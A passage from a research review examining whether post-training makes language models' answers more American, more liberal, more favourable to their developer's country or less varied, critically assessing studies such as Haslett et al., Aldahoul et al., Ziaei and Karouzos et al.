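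The changes are also small. In the Swedish and Arabic example, the chat model was 39 points closer to Swedish speakers than to Arabic speakers, while Llama 2 Chat's largest lead here is 4.5 points. And the US lead can grow even when a model becomes less similar to Americans. If its similarity to Americans fell by 5 points and its similarity to Jordanians by 9, the lead would grow by 4. Something like this happened to text-davinci-003, which resembled both liberal and conservative Americans less than the base model did. The base models' closeness to Nigerians may not mean much, since random answers can produce it.

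Ryan and colleagues found a larger American advantage in how well the models understood people. The models had to guess the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models did about equally badly on all three, with 5% to 8% correct. The SFT stage that turned Mistral into OpenChat, the model behind Starling, raised accuracy by 36 points for American English, 28 for Nigerian and 20 for Indian. Preference training then changed little. The test measured skill, not values, but it shows that one round of SFT can improve accuracy for all three dialects and still improve it most for American English.

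### A reward model that preferred the United States

Preference training would be a likely cause of the American shift if the reward model favoured America. Ryan and colleagues examined Starling's public reward model, which its developers had trained on GPT-4's judgements. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and wrote a standard answer to each with a blank for the country's name. They filled in each of 181 countries, had the reward model score every answer, and averaged each country's rank over all the questions. They reversed the ranking for unflattering questions, such as which country people never want to visit.

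The reward model ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco, and ranked countries in central Africa and the Middle East low. The researchers could compare its ranking of 21 countries with Gallup polls of how favourably Americans see them. The correlation was 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll. They had no similar polls from other countries, so these figures can't show that the ranking reflects specifically American opinions. Many people outside the United States would also put Canada near the top and North Korea at the bottom.

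Starling, the chat model trained with this reward model, did not pick up its preferences. The researchers ranked the countries again, this time by the probability each model gave the same answers. Starling's ranking had little in common with its reward model's and was very close to those of Mistral and the other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the preferences did not carry over because preference training included hardly any questions about countries. A biased reward model is therefore weak evidence that the model trained with it has the same bias.

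### Chinese models that answer like Americans

If American developers and judges caused the shift, Chinese companies' models might answer more like Chinese people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Ernie and Kimi. Their two questionnaires were the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements cover concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and a set of 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Each model answered each questionnaire 20 times, in English and in Chinese.

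The researchers compared the models' average answers with those of individual Chinese and American respondents. They first rescaled each set of ratings to have the same mean and spread, so the comparison depends on which items are rated higher than others and not on a general habit of giving high ratings. The resulting similarity is a correlation, where 1 means the ratings follow the same pattern and 0 means they are unrelated.

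All the models that could be compared gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese companies. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and a model's country of origin made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese narrowed the gaps only slightly.

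Much of the models' resemblance to Americans comes from a few subjects. On the moral questionnaire, Americans and the models gave their highest ratings to statements about care, while Chinese respondents rated these about average. Without the care statements, the gap would shrink by about a third. On the WVS questions, the models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese people did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

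The finding for "all" 20 models is slightly stronger than the data support. Five models, among them GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5, refused to answer some of the WVS questions every time, so the main WVS comparison covers only 15. On the moral questionnaire, the Chinese respondents' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so a model that gave exactly those averages would have seemed slightly American. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that every model's lean toward American answers was much larger, so it explains only a small part of the result.

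This study can't show that post-training caused the resemblance, because it included no base models. Haslett and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes, and the ones they suggest belong to different stages of training. About half of the text on the web is in English, which would affect the base model. Chinese companies may have trained on the output of American chatbots, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing, and this could happen during SFT. Training a model to be harmless could explain the high ratings for care. Researchers could check whether the resemblance was there before post-training, because base versions of Qwen and some of the other families are public. The most likely explanation would be web text if the base version of Qwen already answered like an American, and post-training if it answered like a Chinese person.

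The study compares language models only with Americans and Chinese people, so it also can't show whether the models' answers are closer to American values than to Swedish ones. A model that answered exactly as Swedes do would probably still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people on homosexuality and casual sex.

### How far to the left

There is better evidence that post-training makes answers more liberal. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of three models: Qwen 2.5 7B from China, Falcon 3 from Abu Dhabi and Llama 3.1 70B from the United States. They told each model to answer as an American voter and asked it questions from the Cooperative Election Study, which surveys 60,000 Americans around each national election. They used 46 questions from 2022 and 46 from 2024, on subjects such as abortion,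 gun control, climate change and policing.

To place the models on a single scale, the researchers used the dimension that best captures how Americans' answers correlate, which accounts for 32% of the variation in the 2022 answers. On this dimension, self-described strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The base versions of Qwen and Falcon were near the centre, while Llama's was already at −1.73.

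All three chat versions were near −2.75, almost as far left as strong Democrats. Qwen moved 3.4 points, nearly half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Falcon moved 2.9 points and Llama only 1.0. On the 2024 questions, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points. Post-training therefore seems to have brought the three models to roughly the same position from different starting points, and Llama moved least because it started closest.

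These base models answered fairly consistently rather than at random. The researchers asked every question five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first, and each model's most common answer was the same in both orders at least 85% of the time. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always picked the first option. But this check can't detect a model that answers "Support" to liberal and conservative proposals alike, so some of the base models' centrism could come from a tendency to agree.

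Aldahoul and colleagues also report that the chat versions' views are more consistent than the base models'. They scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, and used the variance of a model's answers to measure inconsistency. An even mix of the two gives a variance of 1. The median voter scores 0.79, equivalent to giving 73% of answers on the same side, and strong partisans average 0.61, equivalent to about 81%. The base models were no more consistent than the median voter, and the chat versions were about as consistent as strong partisans.

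However, this result follows from the shift to the left, so it isn't separate evidence of coherence. The variance of answers scored this way is exactly 1 − m², where m is the average answer. A model that goes from an even mix to mostly liberal answers therefore has to become more "consistent" on this measure, whether or not its views have any deeper connection.

How liberal a finished model looks also depends heavily on the question. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey questions to more than 40 chat models, and all came out on the Democratic side. The liberal lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. When the same researchers asked chat models to decide Supreme Court cases, the models agreed about equally often with the justices from each party.

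The lean was milder when the researchers tested five newer models on 883 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT. Three other language models classified the answers as liberal, conservative or neutral. Between 64% and 80% of the newer models' answers were neutral. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by 7 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 24 for Mistral Large 3. The classifying models often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, someone who asks an ordinary political question seems much less likely to get a partisan answer than you would expect from the survey scores.

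### Earlier signs of the liberal shift

According to *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by David Rozado (2024) used 11 political orientation tests and found a similar difference between base and chat models. But Rozado's base models may have looked neutral only because they answered at random.

Potter and colleagues ran a simulated election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, with 100 votes per model. Of 18 instruction-tuned models, 16 voted for Biden every time. The researchers also tested the base versions of three of these models. Even before post-training, Qwen 1.5 72B voted for Biden every time and Llama 3 70B did so 85 times, while Mixtral split 47 to 53, close to an even split. Llama's 15 votes for Trump all came when his name was listed first, so they may reflect the order of the names more than any political view. The votes therefore provide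 little evidence that post-training shifts models toward Biden, and none that it shifts them toward Trump.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the same three pairs of models to write about the two candidates' policies on 45 topics, rather than choose from fixed options. They used a dictionary of positive and negative words to measure how positive the wording was. The table shows how much more positive the answers about Biden were.

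| Question | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| What are the candidate's policies? | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| What are their positive effects? | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| What are their negative effects? | 0.012 | 0.117 |

On the neutral question, about two thirds of the chat models' difference was already present in the base models, but on the question about negative effects, almost none of it was. The base models may have learned the milder tone about Biden from the news and commentary in their training text, and post-training added to it, especially where the question invited criticism. A dictionary can't distinguish criticism of a policy from a description of a policy on a grim subject, such as crime. But since the topics were the same for both versions of each model, this is unlikely to explain the increase.

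Together, these comparisons make a shift to the left fairly well established for American political questions. But they cover only a handful of model families, and none of them separates the effect of SFT from that of preference training. They also show that initial training contributes to the lean in some of those families.

### Why a liberal model can look American

Aldahoul and colleagues found that the typical chat model was to the left of the median voter on most issues. Models were more liberal than the average strong Democrat in about half of all combinations of model and issue, and more conservative than the average strong Republican in only 3%.

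A shift to the left could nevertheless produce much of the evidence for a shift toward America. Americans accept homosexuality and divorce more readily than people in China, Jordan or Nigeria. A model that becomes more liberal on such questions will therefore move closer to Americans than to those three populations, even if it overshoots the average American. It would not move closer to Americans than to Germans or Australians, many of whom are at least as liberal. Ryan and colleagues found this pattern. Brazil fits less well, since Brazilians are on average more religious than Americans.

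None of these studies tested this explanation, but a researcher could easily do so by splitting the American respondents by party before comparing them with the model. If post-training moved the model toward American Democrats and Germans but away from American Republicans, "liberal" would describe the change better than "American". In that case, conservatives in Texas might have as much reason to complain as conservatives in Amman. If post-training moved the model toward Americans of both parties and away from Germans, "American" would be the better word.

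### Shifts toward the developer's country

The strongest evidence that the average answer doesn't always move in the same direction comes from *It's the humans, not the data*, a study of how models treat countries in international disputes. The researchers tested the base and chat versions of seven models, three from Western companies (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 4 8B) and four from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, Yi 1.5 9B and GLM 4 9B).

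They wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down and kills the crew. A says it was a navigation error, and B says it was deliberate. The model then chooses which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. They filled the blanks with every pairing of eight countries, in both orders, and asked every question in English, French and Chinese.

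A model that really favours China should pick it in the first question and its opponent in the second. The researchers based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which models usually reversed their choice this way. They report favour as log-odds, where 0 means the model is equally likely to side with either country, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and 3 means about 20 to 1. The table shows the Chinese models' results in English.

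| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model was not significantly different from neutral. After post-training, the odds that it would side with China were about 18 to 1, some 21 times higher than before. GLM and Baichuan also moved toward China, but ended close to neutral. Yi moved slightly away from it. All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

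The researchers conclude that six of the seven models shifted toward their developer's country or region. For the Western models, this only means that they moved against China. Mistral is French, but its chat version sided against France in English, with a score of −1.46. It would be more accurate to say that the six models shifted toward their developer's side in a rivalry with China.

Seven models are also very few. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would have moved in the same direction 12.5% of the time. A second test, which accounts for the size of the shifts, gives a probability of 3.2%, but one model, Qwen, contributes much of the total. A comparison between the two groups is somewhat more convincing. All three Western models moved further against China than any Chinese model did, which would happen by chance once in 35 times.

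Some of the individual scores are unreliable. Mistral's base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its starting position is basically unknown. Its chat version gave them 9% in English. GLM's supposed base model behaved so differently from the others that the researchers suspect it had already had some instruction tuning. Yi's chat version often put a bracket before the answer letter, and until the researchers corrected for this, the model seemed to have moved toward China. The researchers acknowledge that the other base models' neutral scores could also mean that the models had preferences that multiple-choice questions failed to bring out.

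The result for Qwen held up in most of the further tests. Telling the chat version to be as neutral as possible reduced its preference for China by about half on the first question. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, and Mistral did the reverse. But the preference was much weaker when Qwen gave a short explanation before answering. Its log-odds fell from 2.91 to 0.84, and it chose China only slightly more often than its opponents. Users usually get an explanation with the answer, so the lower figure may be more relevant.

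The language of the question affected some models too. When asked in French, Mistral's chat version switched from siding against France to slightly favouring it, with a score of +0.45. The researchers describe this as the only case of a chat model favouring France, but they also report positive scores in French for five of the other six chat models. Five of the seven chat models became more favourable to China when asked in Chinese. The base models did too, so this effect may have little to do with post-training.

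### Favouring a country and sharing its values

These results are compatible with the finding by Haslett and colleagues that Chinese models answer like Americans, because the two studies measure different things. A person can think Japan is usually right in its disputes without sharing Japanese views on family life, and many Chinese liberals are patriotic.

Qwen 2.5 7B, which was in both of the main base and chat comparisons, shows that a chat model's answers can be liberal by American standards and still favor China in foreign affairs. Post-training moved its answers on American policy 3.4 points to the left, almost to the position of strong Democrats. Post-training also made its answers favor China over the United States, more strongly than over almost any other country. A larger version of Qwen 2.5 was among the models that Haslett and colleagues found to be closer to Americans than to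 Chinese people on moral questions.

We don't know why post-training had both effects. The company may have paid attention to how Qwen discusses China and taken most of its other training examples from the same sources as other developers. Haslett and colleagues note that the Chinese government requires models to embody socialist values, which would give a company a reason to care about how its model discusses China, but not necessarily about its views on divorce. However, *It's the humans, not the data* found that Qwen's preference was just as strong in ordinary disputes, such as those over trade or borders, as in more politically charged ones. The study could not determine whether the preference was intended or a side effect of training for something else.

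Starling's reward model is another example of how favouring a country can differ from favouring its values. It gave high scores to answers that praised the United States, but those scores don't show whether it would also have scored an American answer to a question about raising children above other answers.

To show that models are not all moving toward the same values, a study needs questions about values themselves, such as obedience, faith or personal freedom. Questions about disputes between countries can show that developers influence their models differently, which also matters. But cultural values would still be flattened if every chatbot supported its own country's government and gave the same liberal advice about marriage.

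### Local norms and personal wishes

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, come closer to measuring values. They asked models to choose between a local custom and a person's own wishes. In one scenario set in India, the custom is to wait for the host before eating, but a guest would like to start while the food is hot. The usual complaint about American values suggests that post-training makes models more individualist. If so, it should make them side with the guest more often.

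The researchers built their scenarios from two existing collections of social norms, one covering 75 countries and the other 149. GPT-4o wrote the conflicting personal wishes, and human reviewers checked a sample of them. The researchers varied the age, gender and home country of the two people in each scenario to produce more than 300,000 test items, all in English. In some items only one person preferred to break with custom, and in others both did.

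Post-training moved the models in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 8B became considerably more willing to put personal wishes first, and Qwen 3 4B became slightly more willing. DeepSeek 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Mistral 7B moved toward the local custom, with Mistral moving the most. The direction did not follow the developer's country, since the two Chinese models moved in opposite directions and so did the two American ones.

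Among the chat versions, Llama sided with the individual in about a third of cases and Qwen in about 14%. Mistral chose the custom more than 99% of the time, even when both people wanted something else. Post-training had made Llama side with the individual more often, so its base version must have chosen the custom more often than the chat version did and is unlikely to have been choosing at random.

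Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says it trained Llama on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, and training for helpfulness might lead a model to give more weight to a person's stated wishes. Mistral mentions little beyond instruction tuning. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation, because such descriptions don't reveal the training data.

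These results are the clearest exception to the claim that post-training always pushes models toward individualism, but less clearly an exception to the claim that it makes them liberal. Advising a guest in India to wait for the host may reflect a belief that people should obey tradition, but it may also reflect a belief that visitors should respect other cultures, which many liberal Americans share. Respect for tradition would also lead a model to advise a young Indian to follow a custom she wants to break at home, whereas courtesy toward other cultures might not. On average, the chat models gave personal wishes the least priority when both people came from the same country, and more when the person breaking the custom was a foreigner. This fits respect for tradition better than courtesy toward other cultures.

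## How much variety of opinion is lost, and for which countries

A model could match the average Kenyan's opinion exactly and still give every simulated Kenyan the same opinion. To find out how much disagreement remains after post-training, Ziaei measured dispersion retention at each stage of one model's training. Dispersion retention is the spread of the model's simulated answers divided by the spread of real people's answers.

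### Standing in for real respondents

The Allen Institute for AI turned Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B into the assistant Tülu 3 through SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning, and released a version from each stage. Ziaei used the base model and these three versions to simulate people who had answered the latest World Values Survey in 12 countries. Five of the countries, Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, are WEIRD, a term from psychology that stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The other seven are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

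Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, and the model had to answer a survey question as that person would, with a single number. One prompt describes a 68-year-old Australian man, a Roman Catholic with strongly traditional views who generally trusts other people and is moderately active in his community. Ziaei tested six questions, which covered how important family is, whether men make better political leaders than women, how much confidence the person has in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating can be justified. Each model received 10,000 respondent-question pairs.

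Ziaei always took the model's most probable answer, so the spread in answers comes almost entirely from differences between the people described. The study therefore tests whether a model can distinguish between people from the same country when given some information about them. It doesn't measure the model's default answers, because every prompt specifies whose view to take.

### Most of the loss comes with SFT

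The table shows dispersion retention at each stage, and how often the model gave exactly the same answer as the real respondent.

| Stage | Correct answers | Retention, all countries | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

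SFT halved the spread, and the later stages barely changed it. The gap between the two groups of countries also opened during SFT. The switch from a plain-text prompt to a conversation may explain part of the drop, but it is less clear why the switch would affect Nigerians more than Australians.

The base model's score of 1.22 means its answers varied more than people's do, which can also happen with random answers. Picking numbers from 1 to 10 at random gives a standard deviation of 2.87. Nigerians' real answers about wife-beating have a standard deviation of 1.99, so random answers would score 1.44 on that question. The equal scores for the two groups of countries may not mean much either, because *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that base models gave very similar answers whichever country they were simulating.

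The base model was also worse at predicting individuals than ignoring the descriptions and always giving the most common answer to each question, which would have been right 52.6% of the time. None of the four copies reached that accuracy, and of the eleven models that Ziaei tested without further training, only OpenAI's GPT-4o did, with 52.8%.

Accuracy, however, penalizes variety. If 60% of people say yes, a model that always says yes is right 60% of the time, while a model that says yes for a random 60% of people matches the population's split of opinion exactly but is right only 52% of the time. The Wasserstein-1 distance compares whole distributions of answers, and on this measure the base model was closer to real people than any other model in the study. Its distance was 0.52, compared with 0.71 after SFT, although the margins of error overlap. The base model's excess variety increased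 the distance less than Tülu 3's shortage of variety did.

The loss was also much larger outside the WEIRD countries. In the WEIRD countries, the model's spread of opinion was 21% too wide before SFT and 19% too narrow after it, so it ended up about as far from the real spread as it started. The margin of error for the result after SFT includes a perfect match. In the other seven countries, the spread went from 22% too wide to 57% too narrow.

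Other post-trained models also showed less spread than people do. Meta's own chat version of the same base model scored 0.71, so Meta's post-training preserved somewhat more variety. GPT-4o scored 0.58, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 0.60, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.87, although Gemini gave no usable answer to about 1,600 of the 10,000 prompts. Developers have since replaced these last three models.

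The gap between the groups of countries was at least 0.20 in every post-trained model except Qwen 3.5 9B, where it was at most 0.08. Ziaei concludes that the gap depends partly on the base model. But Qwen was also the least accurate model, with 38.4% correct. On wife-beating it was right only 18.5% of the time, when answering "never justifiable" every time would have scored 79%. Its gap may therefore be small because it misjudged all the countries. Ziaei also didn't test a base version of Qwen, so the results don't show how post-training affected it.

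### Six questions are very few

An average over six questions depends heavily on which six they are. GPT-4o's overall score of 0.58 hides very different results:

| Question | GPT-4o's dispersion retention |
|---|---|
| Confidence in religious institutions | 1.09 |
| Men make better political leaders | 1.00 |
| Homosexuality justifiable | 0.82 |
| Confidence in the government | 0.49 |
| Importance of family | 0.03 |
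| Wife-beating justifiable | 0.00 |

Without the last two questions, the average would be 0.85. The loss on the importance of family hardly matters, because about 90% of people give the same answer. A study with more divisive questions might have found a much smaller loss.

Another flaw makes the loss look smaller than it is. The descriptions give each respondent's position on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is calculated partly from their answers to the questions about political leaders and homosexuality. The prompts therefore contained part of the answer to these two questions. Without these two questions, Tülu 3's score after DPO drops from 0.64 to 0.50.

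All the prompts were in English, too, while many of the respondents answered in other languages. A prompt in Indonesian might lead a model to express differences of opinion among Indonesians that it doesn't express when prompted in English.

### Nigeria keeps a ninth of its spread

Ziaei's figures for individual countries come from the DPO copy of Tülu 3 after Ziaei trained it further, again with DPO, on real people's answers to 15 other survey questions. The extra training raised its accuracy to 57.9% but lowered its dispersion retention to 0.50. The last column of the table is an estimate of the spread that a best guess from the descriptions would have.

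| Country | Correct answers | Dispersion retention | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Australia | 57.5% | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Germany | 56.9% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Netherlands | 58.9% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Bangladesh | 62.9% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
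| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The model predicted almost the same answers for all 660 Nigerians in the test. Its predictions were still correct more often for Nigerians than for Americans, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would think the model represented Nigerian opinion better.

The division into WEIRD and other countries is rather crude. China and Brazil score closer to the Netherlands than to Nigeria, and the three African countries have the lowest scores. Britain leads partly because the survey didn't ask about wife-beating there, and the model scored 0 on that question everywhere else. With a sixth score of 0, Britain's average would be about 0.73. Ziaei suspects that the countries with the lowest scores appear less often in the text the base model learned from, but didn't measure this.

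### The same answer from everyone

The survey asks people to rate from 1 to 10 whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, with 1 meaning "never justifiable". The survey-trained Tülu 3 answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the question was asked. Real answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. Kenya's average means that at least 27% of respondents there chose a number above 1, even if everyone who did so chose 10. A researcher who used this model to study attitudes to domestic violence in Kenya would wrongly conclude that nobody there considers it justifiable.

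Ziaei explains this by saying that the model had learned the socially desirable answer, which DPO reinforces. This can't be true of the survey training, where the preferred answer was the respondent's own and the rejected one was another respondent's. A Qwen model given the same survey training had a dispersion retention of 1.02 on this question, but GPT-4o, which Ziaei did not train on the survey, also answered 1 for everyone. The uniform answers therefore probably come from general post-training, which often teaches models to condemn violence. They also don't lower a model's accuracy, since 1 is by far the most common answer.

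### What a best guess leaves out

A model that makes its best guess about each person will show less variety than people do, even if it has no bias. Suppose half of a country's people are men, whose answers average 3 on a ten-point scale, and half are women, whose answers average 5. Suppose also that the variance within each sex is 4. The difference between the sexes adds 1, so the variance of all the answers is 5. If you know only a person's sex, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 3 for a man and 5 for a woman. These guesses have a variance of only 1, which gives a dispersion retention of √(1/5), or 0.45.

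The general rule is

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)],

where Y is a person's answer, X is the description, and E[Y | X] is the average answer of people who fit the description. The best guesses reproduce the first term on the right but not the second, which is the disagreement among people with the same description.

Ziaei estimated both terms by grouping survey respondents who would have received the same description, apart from small differences in age. Best guesses based on these descriptions would have a dispersion retention of 0.31 on average, so the descriptions account for only about a tenth of the variance in people's answers. People who share a description, such as two traditional, trusting Orthodox men of the same age in Ethiopia, can still disagree about many things.

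This doesn't explain the gap between countries, because the descriptions don't reveal much less about Nigerians than about people in the West. The best-guess figure is 0.31 for Nigeria and 0.30 for Germany, and Ethiopia's 0.38 is higher than that of every WEIRD country except the United States. Yet the model's actual spread was about twice the best-guess figure in the WEIRD countries and less than half of it in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

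However, Ziaei misapplies this argument to language models by claiming that a model trained with cross-entropy loss, the loss used in SFT, ends up predicting the average answer. Minimizing squared error has that effect. A model that minimized cross-entropy would instead match how often each answer occurs, and if it picked its answers with those frequencies, its dispersion retention would be 1.

The study also uses the model's most probable answers rather than averages, which can remove variety. If 60% of men say yes and 60% of women say no, the most probable answers are yes for men and no for women, as even a split as the real one. If 60% of both say yes, the most probable answer is yes for everyone, and the spread is zero. Nigeria and Ethiopia might therefore score so low because almost every kind of person there has the same most common answer. In that case, the model could still be using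 the descriptions correctly.

Ziaei's temperature experiment helps check this. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its answer. At 0 the model always gives the most probable answer, and at 1 it gives each answer as often as the probability it assigns to it. If the model's probabilities reflected how much Nigerians disagree, a temperature of 1 would bring the disagreement back. But only 3.7% of the survey-trained Tülu 3's answers changed, and its dispersion retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51, and from 0.33 to 0.34 outside the WEIRD countries. The model put nearly all its probability on one answer although it was right only 58% of the time, and the limits of a best guess do not explain this overconfidence.

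The survey-trained Qwen model changed 7.1% of its answers and its score rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but its answers came no closer to the real distribution. Ziaei didn't run the experiment on the ordinary copies of Tülu 3 or at temperatures above 1, so some of the variety lost in general post-training might be easier to restore.

### Other measurements of narrowing

An earlier paper, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), compared base and post-trained models' answers to GlobalOpinionQA with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical answers. For Google's Gemma 7B, post-training increased the distance from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans, from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese people, and from 0.35 to 0.51 for Germans. The two Llama 2 models tested also moved further from all three populations.

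Lost variety explains most of the change better than a shift toward American values does. The models' answers became more concentrated on a few options, and they didn't move closer to Americans' answers, as we would expect from such a shift. GPT-3 changed much less than the others, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the version OpenAI offered as a base model was one.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing in three later models. It measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's answers to 1,000 items from GlobalOpinionQA.

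| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 |

The base models gave only about half of their probability to valid answers, and the researchers dropped the rest and rescaled that half to total 100%. These low divergences therefore describe how a base model would answer if it were limited to the valid options.

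The same study offers some evidence that base models' variety isn't just noise. The researchers showed each model some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, had it predict the others, and compared its confidence with how often it was right. The average gap between the two was 1.5 percentage points for Gemma's base version and 22.3 for its post-trained version. For Qwen it rose from 2.0 to 19.1, but for Llama only from 1.2 to 2.4. A model can keep this gap small just by never being very confident. But the base versions also predicted slightly more answers correctly, so post-training had made Gemma and Qwen much more confident but no more accurate.

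Chat models can often describe more disagreement than they express. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three chat models to answer as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries, and separately to estimate what percentage of such respondents would choose each option. They measured variety with normalized entropy, which is 0 if all the probability is on one option and 1 if it is evenly spread. Real people's answers scored 0.77 on average. The probabilities behind the models' own answers scored between 0.17 and 0.51, while their estimated percentages scored between 0.83 and 0.87, which is slightly too even. Part of this difference comes from the prompts, since asking for a *typical* Mongolian's answer favors the most common one. Liu and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show how much post-training contributed.

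An older result doesn't fit this pattern. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that instruction-tuned models' answers to census questions were generally still more varied than real people's. But it averaged the models' answers over different orders of the options, which can make even a very confident model look varied.

It is less clear whether SFT always causes most of the loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied two versions of OLMo 3 7B, both of which went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They had each version write 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 sets of tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason at length before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO another 4%. In the version trained to answer directly,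 SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. Both versions finished training with slightly more than a third of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the reasoning version lost so much during SFT because its examples came from just two other models. Tülu 3's pattern may also result from its particular training data.

Their measure covers everything a model writes, including stories and code, so it isn't a measure of opinions. On questions from PRISM, many of which concern contested values, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety. Its answers still contradicted each other fairly often, which suggests their wording had converged more than their positions had. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or confusion.

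A model's answers can become more alike even as each one covers more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on yes-or-no questions where sources conflict, using five answers per question from each. Most of the base model's answers argued for one side, though not always the same side. The chat model's answers were more alike but presented both sides much more often. Someone who asks only once may therefore learn more about the disagreement from the chat model, even though its answers would score worse on every measure of spread in this section.

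## Whether the effect carries across languages

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions in English. Post-training could make a model's English answers more liberal and less varied without changing its answers in Hindi or Arabic. Critics of cultural flattening assume that the changes carry over to other languages, although most post-training examples are in English. The changes could carry over because a model uses the same internal states for all its languages, because it reasons in English whatever language the question is in, or because its training rewards the same answer in every language.

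### One network for every language

A language model uses one network for all its languages, so training on an English answer changes parameters that the model also uses to write Arabic. Its Arabic answers can therefore change even if the training data contains no Arabic. How much they change depends on how similarly the model represents the two languages. If the English and Arabic words for abortion produce nearly the same internal state, training that links this state to approval will affect answers in both languages. If they produce very different states, the Arabic answers may hardly change.

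Research on models' internal states has found a good deal of sharing between languages. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) summarizes two such studies. One found that models such as Llama 3.1 represent concepts in an English-centred way even when the prompt is in another language. The other traced the internal steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that some parts work the same way in every language while others are specific to one, and that English often dominates when languages compete. These results make it plausible that values transfer between languages, but they don't measure that transfer.

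Weeber and colleagues tested transfer across languages more directly. They trained models on English party manifestos, and the models' political opinions shifted almost equally in five languages. But all five were Western European languages with plenty of training text. Training in English might shift a model's opinions less in Hindi than in German.

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, studied languages that are further apart. They asked mT5, a multilingual model that fills in blanks, 237 World Values Survey questions in the 13 languages that Arora and colleagues had chosen. They then trained the model on 2,000 sentences in a single language, from Wikipedia, news articles, the Bible or the Quran, and repeated the questions in all 13. Between 7% and 43% of the answers changed, depending on the text and the languages.

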